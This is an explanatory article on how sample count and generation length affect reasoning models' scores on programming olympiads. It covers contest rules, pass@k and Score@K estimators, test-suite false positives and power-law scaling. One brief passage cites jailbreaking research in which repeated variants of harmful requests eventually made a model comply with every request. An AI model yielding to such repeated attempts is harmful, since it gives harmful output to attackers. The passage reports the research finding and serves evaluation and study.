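# Test-time compute scaling in reasoning models: how sample count and generation length affect competitive-programming scores

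## Contest rules, reasoning models and the scores used to compare them

Test-time compute is the computation a trained language model uses while it answers, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Developers can increase test-time compute without changing the model, either by asking it the same question many times and keeping the best answer or by letting it work longer on each answer. Both methods raise scores on programming contests, in some cases by enough to move a model from the bronze-medal range to gold.

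Contests suit this research because a computer marks every program and hundreds of people have attempted the same problems under known rules. The most important contest here is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly competition for secondary-school students. The IOI limits how many programs each contestant can submit, but a model can write far more, so researchers publish scores both with and without the limit. The two scores can differ by more than 100 points out of 600.

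### From problem statement to program

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers three of them: o1, o1-ioi (a version of o1 specialised for the olympiad) and the later o3. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The training made the model better at finding its own errors, splitting a task into manageable parts and trying another approach when the first one fails.

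Given a contest problem, the model writes its reasoning first and then the program, which is the only part the judge receives. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) prompted the model for step-by-step reasoning followed by a complete C++ program in a single code block. Their software extracts the code and discards any output that has no program or whose program does not compile.

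Reasoning models generate many tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before they give a final program. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, measured average outputs on the 2025 olympiad problems of 85,927 tokens for GLM-5.2 and 120,456 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An IOI source file may not exceed 50 KiB, so most of those tokens must be reasoning. Some systems also run code while reasoning. OpenAI found that o3 often writes a simple but slow program and compares its outputs with those of a faster program before submitting the faster one.

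A sample is one independent attempt at a problem, normally ending in one program. Two samples from the same prompt usually differ because the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each drawn token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next probabilities. If one run writes "sort" where another writes "search", the two may go on to use different algorithms, and one may be correct while the other is not.

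### More samples or longer samples

The pool size, K, is the number of samples drawn, and it means little without its unit. Samadi and colleagues drew up to 5,000 samples per subtask (a part of a problem with its own points), or up to 195,000 over the 39 subtasks of their benchmark. OpenAI drew 1,024 samples per problem for o3, or 6,144 for a whole contest. The totals differ by a factor of about 32, although 5,000 is only about five times 1,024. OpenAI's report is inconsistent about the unit for o1-ioi, giving 10,000 samples per subtask in its description of the method but 10,000 per problem in its account of the live contest.

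The other way to use more compute is to generate longer samples. Researchers limit sample length with a token cap, the maximum number of tokens a model may generate in one sample, including its reasoning. Samadi and colleagues set it at 120,000 for three of their four models and at 64,000 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, in each case the limit of the model's architecture. A sample that reaches the cap while the model is still reasoning contains no finished program and scores zero. Raising the cap does not affect samples that would have ended before reaching it, so doubling the cap normally less than doubles the compute used, whereas doubling the pool of samples roughly doubles it.

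Sample count and generation length also affect running time differently. Samples are independent, so a developer with enough machines can run thousands in parallel. Within a sample, each token depends on all the tokens before it, so extra machines do much less to shorten the wait. This delay constrains a system competing live in a five-hour session.

### How the IOI awards points

Contestants work alone on six problems, three on each of two days, with five hours per day. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, for a maximum of 600. The organisers divide every problem into subtasks, each with its own limits on the input and its own share of the points. For example, one subtask might limit lists to 1,000 numbers where the full problem allows a million. A program that is fast enough only for the short lists earns only that subtask's points. The 2025 problems had between two and twelve subtasks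 each.

The grading system runs a submitted program on test cases that contestants cannot see, under time and memory limits. These limits are generous, and the IOI's 2025 rules give the example of setting them at twice what the expected solution needs. A program that exceeds the time limit therefore usually needs a faster algorithm. The score for a subtask is the lowest score on any of its test cases, so failing one case can reduce the subtask's score to zero. Some subtasks allow partial scores on a test case, which is why total scores can include decimals.

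A contestant may submit more than once, and the grading system keeps the best result for each subtask. In an example given in both the 2025 and 2026 IOI rules, one program earns 30 points on one subtask and 10 on another, and a second program earns 0 and 40 on the same subtasks. The contestant receives 30 + 40 = 70 points, although each program alone would score only 40.

The submission limit is 50 programs per problem. Contestants must also wait a minute between submissions to the same problem, except in the last 15 minutes. A failed submission carries no other penalty. After one, the contestant sees the score on every subtask and, for each subtask not fully solved, the reason one test case scored low, such as a wrong output or a time-out. The test data stays hidden, and the rules treat reverse-engineering it to fit a solution to it as cheating.

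These rules favour repeated sampling. A system's score on each subtask comes from its best program for that subtask, and a bad program does harm only if it takes one of the 50 submission slots from a better one.

### The ICPC's all-or-nothing scoring

Some of the later evidence comes from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university students that is scored differently from the IOI. Teams of three share one computer for five hours, and the 2025 World Finals had 12 problems. A team solves a problem only if one of its programs passes every hidden test, so a slow method that would earn part of the points at the IOI earns none at the ICPC.

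Under the ICPC's 2025 rules, unchanged on this point for 2026, a team's time for a solved problem runs from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for each earlier rejected one. A team whose program passes at minute 100 after three rejections therefore has a time of 160 minutes for that problem. Programs that fail to compile add no penalty, and neither do failures on problems the team never solves. The ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems solved and uses time only to separate teams that are level, so submitting many doubtful programs can lower a system's rank among those teams but cannot reduce the number of problems it has solved.

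ICPC teams also get less feedback from the judge than IOI contestants do. A team whose program fails is told only that it was rejected and the general reason, whereas an IOI contestant with a partly working program can see which subtasks it has solved.

### Where the medal lines fall

Researchers usually compare an IOI score with the gold threshold, the lowest total that won a human contestant a gold medal. According to the IOI, the threshold was 359.71 points in 2024, which papers often round to 360, and 438.30 in 2025. Ficek and colleagues give 361.12 for 2026. This is consistent with the Malaysian team's results that year, as SAYS's *4 Malaysians Just Pulled Off A Historic Result* (2026) reports that 380.01 points won gold and 358.76 won silver. The silver threshold was 289.31 in 2024 and 338.01 in 2025.

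The medal cutoffs change from year to year because medals depend on rank. Roughly the top twelfth of contestants receive gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze. A score of 400 would have won gold in 2024 and 2026 but silver in 2025. The best human total also changed, from 591.23 in 2025 to 498.27 in 2026. Raw points from different years are therefore not comparable. A model's margin over the gold cutoff is a better guide, but still a rough one, because models and teenage contestants may fail on different problems.

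In this literature, "gold-level" means that a score reached the gold-medal cutoff, not that anyone awarded a medal. Ficek and colleagues ran their system during the 2026 contest, but they note that it was not an official contestant and that the IOI did not supervise the run. Many other results come from models run on the problems after the contest ended. Margins can also be small. GenCluster, the method of Samadi and colleagues, passed the 2025 cutoff by 8.45 points.

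### Four ways to report a result

The simplest measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples solves a problem completely. It suits the ICPC, where only complete solutions count. Pass@k describes what to expect from a fresh set of k samples, not what one particular set contained. For example, if a model fully solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, its pass@1 is 0.5% and its pass@200 is about 63% rather than 100%, because some sets of 200 samples will contain two or three correct programs and others none.

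pass@k ignores partial credit, so IOI studies use Score@K. This is the contest score a system would get if it could submit all K samples and count the best result on each subtask. It is also known as the unlimited-submission score. Different programs may supply the points for different subtasks, as in the 30 + 40 example. Nobody could obtain this score in a real contest with a pool larger than the limit. It measures what the pool contains, and the researcher needs the official tests to work it out.

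The submitted score is the contest score a system earns within the submission limit. With a large pool of programs, the system has to choose which ones to submit without knowing which are correct. The selection gap is Score@K minus the submitted score from the same pool, which gives the points available in the pool that the system failed to select.

Suppose a problem has two subtasks, worth 40 points for small inputs and 60 for large ones, and a model writes 200 programs for it:

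| Programs in the pool | Method | Points each would earn |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | wrong | 0 |
| 120 | correct but slow | 40 |
| 1 | correct and fast | 100 |

Score@200 on this problem is 100 because of the single fast program. To choose 50 programs to submit, the system runs all 200 on some small test inputs of its own and sorts them into clusters, which are groups of programs treated as alike, usually because they give the same outputs on the same inputs. The fast program and the 120 slow ones all answer small inputs correctly, so they land in one cluster of 121. The system submits 50 programs from that cluster and happens to leave out the fast one. The submitted score is therefore 40, and the selection gap is 60.

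Drawing more samples does not solve this by itself. Submitting 50 programs picked at random from a pool of any size is no better, on average, than drawing 50 samples and submitting all of them. A larger pool improves the score only to the extent that the system chooses better than chance. In the example, a few large test inputs would have separated the fast program from the slow ones.

The definition of the gap requires the submitted score and Score@K to come from the same pool of samples. Some systems have no single fixed pool because they read the judge's feedback on early submissions and write new programs in response. Comparing such a system's submitted score with a Score@K from another batch of samples mixes the effect of how well the system chooses programs with the effect of the feedback.

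o1-ioi's score at the 2024 olympiad depended on the submission limit. With 50 submissions per problem, the system scored 213 points, about 147 below the gold threshold of 359.71. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 per problem, it scored 362.14, just over two points above the threshold.

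## How a score is computed from a pool of sampled programs

Pass@k and Score@K are averages over every pool a model might produce, but a researcher has to estimate them from the pool already drawn. The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to draw k samples for each problem and count the problems with at least one correct program. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes only a single yes or no. Drawing more than k samples per problem and using all of them reduces the noise.

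### The pass@k estimator

The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 short Python problems. For each problem they drew n = 200 samples, counted the c programs that passed the tests, and computed, for values of k up to 100:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

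Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Since n−c of the samples are wrong, the fraction is the share of groups of k samples that contain no correct program. One minus that fraction is the share that contain at least one correct program. The benchmark score is the average of this value over all problems. For Codex, it rose from 28.8% with one sample per problem to 70.2% with 100.

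Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and one is correct. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten, 126 leave out the correct program, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many fresh pools equals the true pass@k. Chen and colleagues proved this algebraically, and Walder and Karkhanis (2025) gave a shorter argument in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. Let p be the true chance that one sample is correct. Any group of k samples consists of k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1−p)^k. This holds for every group, so the expected fraction of groups in which every sample fails is also (1−p)^k, even though the groups overlap.

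Substituting c/n for p and reporting 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives a score that is too low on average. In the ten-program example, it gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41% instead of 50%. This calculation is equivalent to drawing programs from the pool and putting each one back, so the same wrong program can use up two of the five attempts. The score is too low on average because the failure probability (1−p)^k falls steeply when p is small and then flattens out, so underestimating p raises the estimated failure rate by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

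The error is large when k is close to n. The model in the earlier example, which solves a problem once in 200 attempts, has a true pass@200 of about 63%, but the shortcut gives an average of about 47% on pools of 200 samples. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. The bias shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that drew more samples would seem to have a better model.

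An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. When n equals k, there is only one possible group of k samples, so the estimate for a problem is either 0% or 100%. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculated the largest possible error for several benchmarks and settled on two to four times as many samples as k. That ratio came from averages over whole benchmarks, some with hundreds of problems, so it may not be enough for an olympiad with six.

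The formula does not work when k is larger than n, and Walder and Karkhanis proved that no unbiased estimator exists in that case. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) gives bounds that show how much remains unknown. Suppose a fifth of the problems on a large benchmark have no correct program among 200 samples. From that figure alone, the share still unsolved at 400 samples could be anywhere from 4% to 20%. It would be 4% if all the problems were equally hard and the failures were due to chance, and 20% if the model could never solve the problems it failed.

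*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the exact variance of the estimator and points out that substituting the observed success rate gives an estimated error of zero when no sampled program succeeds. This treats the model as certain never to solve the problem, but a model that succeeds on 0.06% of attempts will still have no successes in about one in 20 pools of 5,000 programs.

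### Adding partial credit

With partial credit, the goal is to estimate the expected best score among k samples. Walder and Karkhanis proved that averaging over all groups of k samples in the pool also gives an unbiased estimate in this case.

Sort the n scores upward, so that s(1) is the lowest and s(n) the highest. The score s(i) is the best in a group if the group contains sample i and takes its other k−1 members from the i−1 samples below it. There are C(i−1, k−1) such groups. The expected best score is therefore

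Σ s(i) · C(i−1, k−1) / C(n, k), summed from i = k to n.

Tied scores can go in any order. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula gives the same answer as the pass@k estimator.

In a hypothetical 20-point subtask, eight of ten sampled programs score 0, one scores 12 and one scores 20. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. The 20-point program is in 36 of these groups, another 28 contain the 12-point program but not the 20-point one, and 56 contain only zeros. The expected best score of three samples is therefore (36 × 20 + 28 × 12) / 120 = 8.8 points, compared with 3.2 for one sample.

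| Group size k | Best score is 20 | Best score is 12 | Best score is 0 | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 30% | 23.3% | 46.7% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20 |

Multiplying pass@3 by the subtask's 20 points would give only 6, because the 12-point program would count for nothing.

To get a contest score, a researcher applies the formula to each subtask separately, adds the results within each problem, and then adds the problem totals. One program may supply scores for several subtasks, which makes those scores correlated, but the expected total is still the sum of the expected subtask scores.

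### One pool or separate runs

Samadi and colleagues graded all 5,000 programs per subtask with the IOI's official graders. For smaller K, they estimated Score@K by random sampling instead of using the exact formula. They picked K programs at random, recorded the best score, and averaged 20 such draws. This approximates the average over all groups of K programs, with some extra noise from using only 20 of them. At K = 5,000 the only possible group is the whole pool, so they reported a single run. Their comparison of scores with and without the submission limit averages five runs at each smaller K and uses a single run at 5,000.

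Ficek and colleagues instead divided their samples into separate runs, added up the best score on each subtask within each run, and averaged these totals across runs. They used 1,000 runs for the final Score@1 results and five runs of 200 samples, or 1,000 samples per problem, for Score@200. Putting all 1,000 samples into the formula would usually give a more precise average, but the differences between separate runs show how much the score would change if someone repeated the experiment.

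Repeated draws from one pool do not show how much the score would vary between pools. Two random draws of 1,000 programs from a pool of 5,000 share 200 on average, and as K, the number drawn, approaches 5,000, the draws become nearly identical. The spread of their scores therefore shrinks to zero, even though a new pool could give quite a different score.

If a model solves a 20-point subtask once in 5,000 attempts on average, about 37% of pools of 5,000 contain no solution, and every draw from such a pool scores 0. Another 37% contain exactly one solution, and the single run at K = 5,000 then scores 20. The true expected score is 12.6, but a single run can score only 0 or 20. GenCluster's gold-level result of 446.75 also comes from a single run at K = 5,000, and it exceeded the gold threshold by less than half the value of this hypothetical subtask.

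Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that an error estimate covers only the sources of random variation that the researcher repeats. Resampling the problems while keeping the stored answers leaves out the variation from new answers. To include it, researchers need independent reruns, each of which repeats any selection of programs. Ficek and colleagues reran one full system, which also used the judge's feedback, five times on the 2026 olympiad, and its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8.

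Taking more samples also does little to help predict how a model would do on next year's problems. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and made 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as unrelated gave a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate. The correct figure was 0.073, because repeated attempts at one task provide no information about the difficulty of tasks outside the sample. With six tasks of this kind, the standard error would be about 0.12 even with unlimited attempts. This uncertainty affects a claim that a model is generally at gold-medal level, but not a claim about the 2025 problems alone.

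### What has to match before two scores can be compared

K is the number of programs per subtask in GenCluster but per problem for Ficek and colleagues, so K = 200 would mean 7,800 programs in GenCluster and means 1,200 for Ficek and colleagues. Plotting both curves against K on the same axis would hide that difference.

The prompts also differ. Samadi and colleagues cut each problem statement down to one subtask, removing everything about the others. The model then makes K attempts at each subtask, even the easy ones that need far fewer. Ficek and colleagues show all the subtasks and, in their published prompts, ask the model to choose one as its target. The model's choices determine how the 200 samples divide among the subtasks, so a hard subtask may get only a few serious attempts. But a program written for the full problem can also score on the easier subtasks without extra samples. A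 gap between two scores could therefore come from the prompt rather than the model.

Token caps can also differ, and their effect on the score depends on the model's settings. Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on competition mathematics with a cap of 81,920 tokens. 16% of its answers reached the cap at the high reasoning setting, and none did at the low setting. Raising the cap could therefore change the score at the high setting but not at the low one.

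Sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, can also favour small or large sample counts. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The higher temperature produces more varied programs, which helps when only one of them has to work. A study that uses 0.8 throughout will therefore give that model a lower pass@1 score than it could achieve, and exaggerate the gain from drawing more samples.

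A model may also have seen the problems during training. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 problems by hand for this reason, after finding more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, an online contest site. A model that can reproduce a published solution may earn full points with its first sample, in which case the score measures memory.

Ficek and colleagues removed the IOI 2025 problems from their own training data, along with duplicates. That filter does not cover the earlier training of the models they started from, or of the model that wrote their training examples. They also used the 2025 problems to choose the design of their 2026 system, so its 2025 scores may be somewhat inflated even if no solution leaked. Their 2026 run avoids both issues because it took place before the organisers released the 2026 problems.

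### When wrong programs pass the tests

All these formulas assume that the judge's verdict is correct. But a test suite checks only a limited number of inputs, so a wrong program that handles all of them counts as correct. Such false positives were common in early datasets. DeepMind's *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimated that 62% of the solutions its dataset initially accepted were wrong. Generating extra tests and filtering the problems reduced the estimate to 4%, although many programs that were correct but too slow still passed. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad and university contest problems, found that every model's score fell as the number of test cases increased.

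Official contest tests are better, but they also let some wrong programs pass. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked 20,375 programs for 106 problems, all accepted by the Japanese contest site AtCoder. They gave an AI agent each problem statement and one correct solution and had it write difficult test inputs. They counted an accepted program as wrong only if it failed on an input that met the problem's stated limits. They used eight reference solutions to establish the right output and made further checks where these were in doubt.

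The agent exposed 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of the sample, across 74 problems. Combining the results of five agents raised the total to 906, or 4.4%. Both figures are minimums and exclude programs that were only too slow. The official tests were still stronger overall. On a separate set of rejected programs, they caught 1,136 that the first agent's tests missed.

People wrote those AtCoder programs, and the false-positive rate for programs sampled from a model could be higher or lower. But even rare false positives matter when many programs are sampled. If one sample in 1,000 is wrong but passes, pass@1 rises by only 0.1 percentage points, while a pool of 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of containing such a program and a pool of 5,000 has a 99% chance. False positives inflate scores most on the hardest subtasks, where the model may have no correct program and the false positive supplies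 all the points.

Tests can also fail correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) examined 122 problems from CodeContests, the AlphaCode dataset, and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected solutions listed as correct. Some of these problems allow several valid answers but the tests accept only one, and some test inputs violate the problem's specification. Rejecting correct programs lowers scores, though extra samples can partly offset this when one happens to print the expected answer.

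Using the official graders for IOI scores removes one source of unfairness. A wrong program that passes the official tests would have earned a human contestant the same points, so a submitted score can fairly be compared with the medal line. Comparing Score@K with the medal line is harder to defend on this ground, because a contestant has 50 chances per problem to get past a weak test, while a pool of 5,000 programs per subtask provides thousands of chances.

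## Why scores rise with the number of samples, and how fast

If one sample fully solves a subtask with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent samples does so is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table below shows this chance for the three values of K (samples per subtask) that Samadi and colleagues used to compare models on the 2025 olympiad.

| Chance of success per sample (p) | K = 50 | K = 1,000 | K = 5,000 |
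|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.00001 | 0.05% | 1% | 5% |

When p is small, the chance that a pool contains at least one correct program depends almost entirely on pK, the average number of correct programs in a pool, because (1 − p)^K is close to e^(−pK). If the average is one, the chance is 63%, and if the average is three, it is 95%. Going from a 10% chance to a 90% chance takes about 22 times as many samples, however hard the subtask is.

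Each extra sample adds less to the chance of success than the one before, because it helps only if all the earlier ones failed. If each sample has a probability p = 0.001 of being correct, the first 1,000 samples add 63 percentage points, the next 1,000 add 23 and the 1,000 after that add 9.

The expected Score@K for a contest is the sum of each subtask's points multiplied by the chance that at least one of K samples solves it. A 20-point subtask with p = 0.0001 contributes 0.1 points on average at K = 50 and 7.9 at K = 5,000. If a subtask gives partial credit, the same formula works for each score level, with p as the chance that one sample reaches at least that level.

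### Why a whole benchmark improves slowly

For a single problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with K. The average over a benchmark falls much more slowly because the problems have very different values of p. Take five problems with p = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001:

| Samples per problem | Average share solved | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | |
| 10 | 15% | 13 points |
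| 100 | 35% | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 55% | 20 points |
| 10,000 | 75% | 20 points |
| 100,000 | 93% | 18 points |

Over most of this range, taking ten times as many samples solves about one more problem. The easier problems are already solved nearly every time, and the harder ones are still rarely solved. The average rises almost linearly with the logarithm of K, even though each problem goes from rarely solved to nearly always solved within one or two tenfold increases in K.

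Real benchmarks show the same effect. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had a 0.02% chance of being solved per sample, 10,000 samples would have solved about 86% of them. Nearly all the model's successes must therefore have come from a small group of problems, and its success rate on the rest must have been far below the average.

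### When the failure rate follows a power law

A common way to describe this spread is to treat p as a random draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A small α means many problems with p close to zero.

The average failure rate after K samples is the integral of (1 − p)^K f(p). Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^K only raises the power of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + K − 1, so the integral is another Beta constant:

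average failure rate = B(α, β + K) / B(α, β)

This ratio is the product of K factors, (β + i) / (α + β + i) for i from 0 to K − 1. Each factor is the chance that the next sample fails on a problem where i samples have already failed. The chance that it succeeds is α / (α + β + i), which is about α/i when i is large. This chance falls as failures accumulate because the problems still unsolved are harder on average.

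Removing a fraction α/i of the remaining failures at each step i multiplies the failure rate after K steps by roughly e^(−α ln K), which is K^(−α). The exact limit also includes a constant factor, Γ(α + β) / Γ(β), where the gamma function Γ extends the factorial to non-integers. This relationship is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another.

For example, with α = 0.35 and β = 5, the model solves 6.5% of problems with one sample. The share still unsolved is 67% after 10 samples, 34% after 100, 15% after 1,000 and 7% after 10,000. From 100 samples on, each tenfold increase in samples cuts the unsolved share to about 45% of its previous value, and halving that share takes about seven times as many samples. After 1,000 failed samples on a problem, the next sample has a 0.035% chance of solving it.

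These values are within the range that Levi (2024) found in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* by fitting the *Large Language Monkeys* curves for mathematics and coding. In the notation used here, α was about 0.35 and β was between 2 and 20. Levi also multiplied the curve by a ceiling, the largest share of problems the model could ever solve.

Levi showed that a different model fits about as well. It gives every problem the same failure probability but makes attempts correlated, so each attempt counts for less than the one before. We therefore cannot tell from the shape of the average curve why it flattens. For separate samples from the same prompt, differences between problems are the more natural explanation, because the software draws each sample independently.

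The Beta distribution is a special case of a more general result. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proves that the average failure rate falls as K^(−b) for large K if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The "only if" direction needs mild regularity conditions. They state the theorem for the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is almost equal to the failure rate when that rate is small.

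After K samples, the model has solved nearly all the problems whose per-sample success probability p is well above 1/K and almost none of those with p well below it. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/K. If the density of p near zero is C·p^(b−1), that share is proportional to K^(−b).

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) derive the constant in *More Bang for the Buck*. They substitute z = pK in the integral for the failure rate. For large K, (1 − p)^K then becomes e^(−z), and the integral becomes C·Γ(b)·K^(−b). They add that b is usually below 1 for language models, which makes the average number of samples needed to solve a problem infinite, because a few extremely hard problems dominate the average.

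If a benchmark has few very hard problems, however, the failure rate can fall faster than any power of K. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that this happens when the density of p drops fast enough near zero. In data on jailbreaking, where an attacker tries many versions of a harmful request until a model complies, Schaeffer and colleagues found one model whose curve did not follow a power law. That model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, eventually complied with every request in the test, and no group of requests was very resistant.

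The score on a fixed contest cannot follow a power law forever, because the contest has a finite number of subtasks. Once K is well above 1/p for the hardest subtask the model can solve, the remaining failure rate on solvable subtasks shrinks exponentially and the score levels off. A power law can describe the score only over the range of K in which the model keeps solving new subtasks as K grows.

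### Straight lines and power laws in measured curves

The earliest large measurements on contest problems came from DeepMind in 2022. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reported two solve rates, pass@k and 10@k. 10@k is the share of problems solved when the system draws k samples per problem but may submit only ten. Both rates rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of k, although 10@k flattened slightly at large k.

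For the largest model, with 41 billion parameters, the 10@k results on the validation problems were:

| Samples per problem | Solved with ten submissions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 7.0 points |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 4.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 3.6 points |

Each step takes ten times as many samples as the one before and raises the solve rate by less. Part of this slowdown comes from having to choose which programs to submit. AlphaCode discarded programs that failed the examples in the problem statement. This removed about 99% of the samples but could still leave tens of thousands for one problem. A correct program that appears once in a million samples counts only if it is among the ten submitted. When AlphaCode skipped this filtering and chose its ten submissions at random, the solve rate stayed flat however many samples it drew.

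Over a limited range, a straight line in log K and a power law in the failure rate can be almost the same curve. K^(−α) equals e^(−α ln K), which is close to 1 − α ln K when α ln K is small, that is, when the failure rate changes only slightly over the range measured.

Two curves drawn through AlphaCode's scores at 10,000 and 1,000,000 samples predict nearly the same score at 100,000. A straight line against the logarithm of the sample count gives 27.9%, and a power law in the failure rate gives 28.0%. The measured score was 28.2%. At 100 million samples, the curves give 39.7% and 38.9%, so even an experiment with 100 times as many samples would hardly distinguish them.

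The two forms differ clearly when a model is close to solving every problem. *Large Language Monkeys* ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* later calculated more points from the same data. The table compares the results with the two curves that pass through the values at 16 and 100 samples.

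| Samples per problem | Measured share unsolved | Straight line in log K | Power law in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33.1% | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| 100 | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 1,000 | 6.7% | below zero | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | below zero | 3.3% |

At 1,000 samples, the straight line predicts that the model solves more than 100% of the problems, while the power law is close to the measured value. At 10,000 samples, the power law predicts twice as many unsolved problems as were observed. Only two of the 128 problems had no correct answer by then, so the benchmark's finite size strongly affects the last value.

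*Large Language Monkeys* fitted another curve, modeling the logarithm of pass@k as a power law in k. This is nearly the same as a power law for the failure rate when pass@k is close to 100%, but quite different when it is low. The curve fitted most models and tasks well and some poorly, most visibly Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal mathematics proofs. Since several formulas fit the same points, a good fit over two or three tenfold increases in k is weak evidence of how pass@k will change over the next one.

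### Predicting a large pool from a small one

A developer deciding whether to draw 5,000 samples per subtask may want to predict the result from the first 50. The usual method was to estimate pass@k for every k up to the number of samples drawn, plot the logarithms and extend a straight line. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found several faults in this method.

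The points all come from the same samples and their precision varies with k, which violates ordinary regression's assumptions that points are independent and equally precise. On a single problem with both successes and failures, the estimate at one value of k determines the estimates at higher values, so the extra points add no information. The benchmark scores may also not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of k larger than those observed.

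The last of these faults can cause very large errors. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% at k = 1 to 17% at k = 10, mostly because of the first term. If it kept falling by the same factor with each tenfold increase in k, it would reach 0.08% at k = 10,000. The true figure is 4%, because by then nearly all the failures come from the slowly falling second term, which accounted for only 10% of them at k = 1.

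Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed estimating the distribution of p instead of extending the curve. On simulated data, their method's relative error was about a tenth that of a straight-line fit. But the method sorted the observed success rates into bins before fitting, and Kazdan and colleagues, a team that included Schaeffer, showed that this binning put too much weight on very hard problems. As a result, the method underestimated pass@k for large k.

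The replacement fits a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. A problem with no successes in 20 attempts then counts as evidence that p is small, without p being set to zero. The method also gives each new sample to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Hard problems therefore get more samples than easy ones. Whether an easy problem has p = 0.25 or 0.75 hardly affects a prediction for k = 1,000, but the number of problems with p near 0.001 affects it a great deal.

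Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on coding, mathematics and jailbreaking data, using 10,000 samples per problem to get nearly exact values for comparison. In one test, they gave each method 10,000 samples for the whole benchmark, at most 1% of the full data. The new method came closest to the true curves, with a mean squared error less than a tenth of the others' for some models. Straight-line fits often predicted success rates above 100%.

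They also ran a simulation with 64 problems, 256 samples in total and a prediction for k = 1,000. Converted to typical errors in percentage points, the results were:

| Method | Equal samples per problem | More samples for hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with bins | 17 | 5 |
| Beta fit to the counts | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This simulation favours the new method because it drew the success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. That is a Beta distribution (α = β = 1), so the method's main assumption was exactly right. On the real data, the team found it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the uneven sampling.

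*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* tested the Beta assumption on real success rates. It calculated the results that 64 samples per problem would give on unlimited problems with the same mix of difficulty, fitted a Beta distribution to those results, and used the fit to predict the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 samples.

| Benchmark and model | Predicted unsolved | Reference value |
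|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 72.3% | 68.1% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.001% | 0.21% |

Three of the predictions are usable, but the one for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is too low by a factor of about 200. The model solved all but one of these problems on more than 20% of attempts, and the remaining one on 13 attempts in 10,000. A Beta curve fitted to so many easy problems gives almost no weight to a single very hard one. An olympiad could easily have this pattern, with many subtasks the model solves routinely and one or two it almost never solves.

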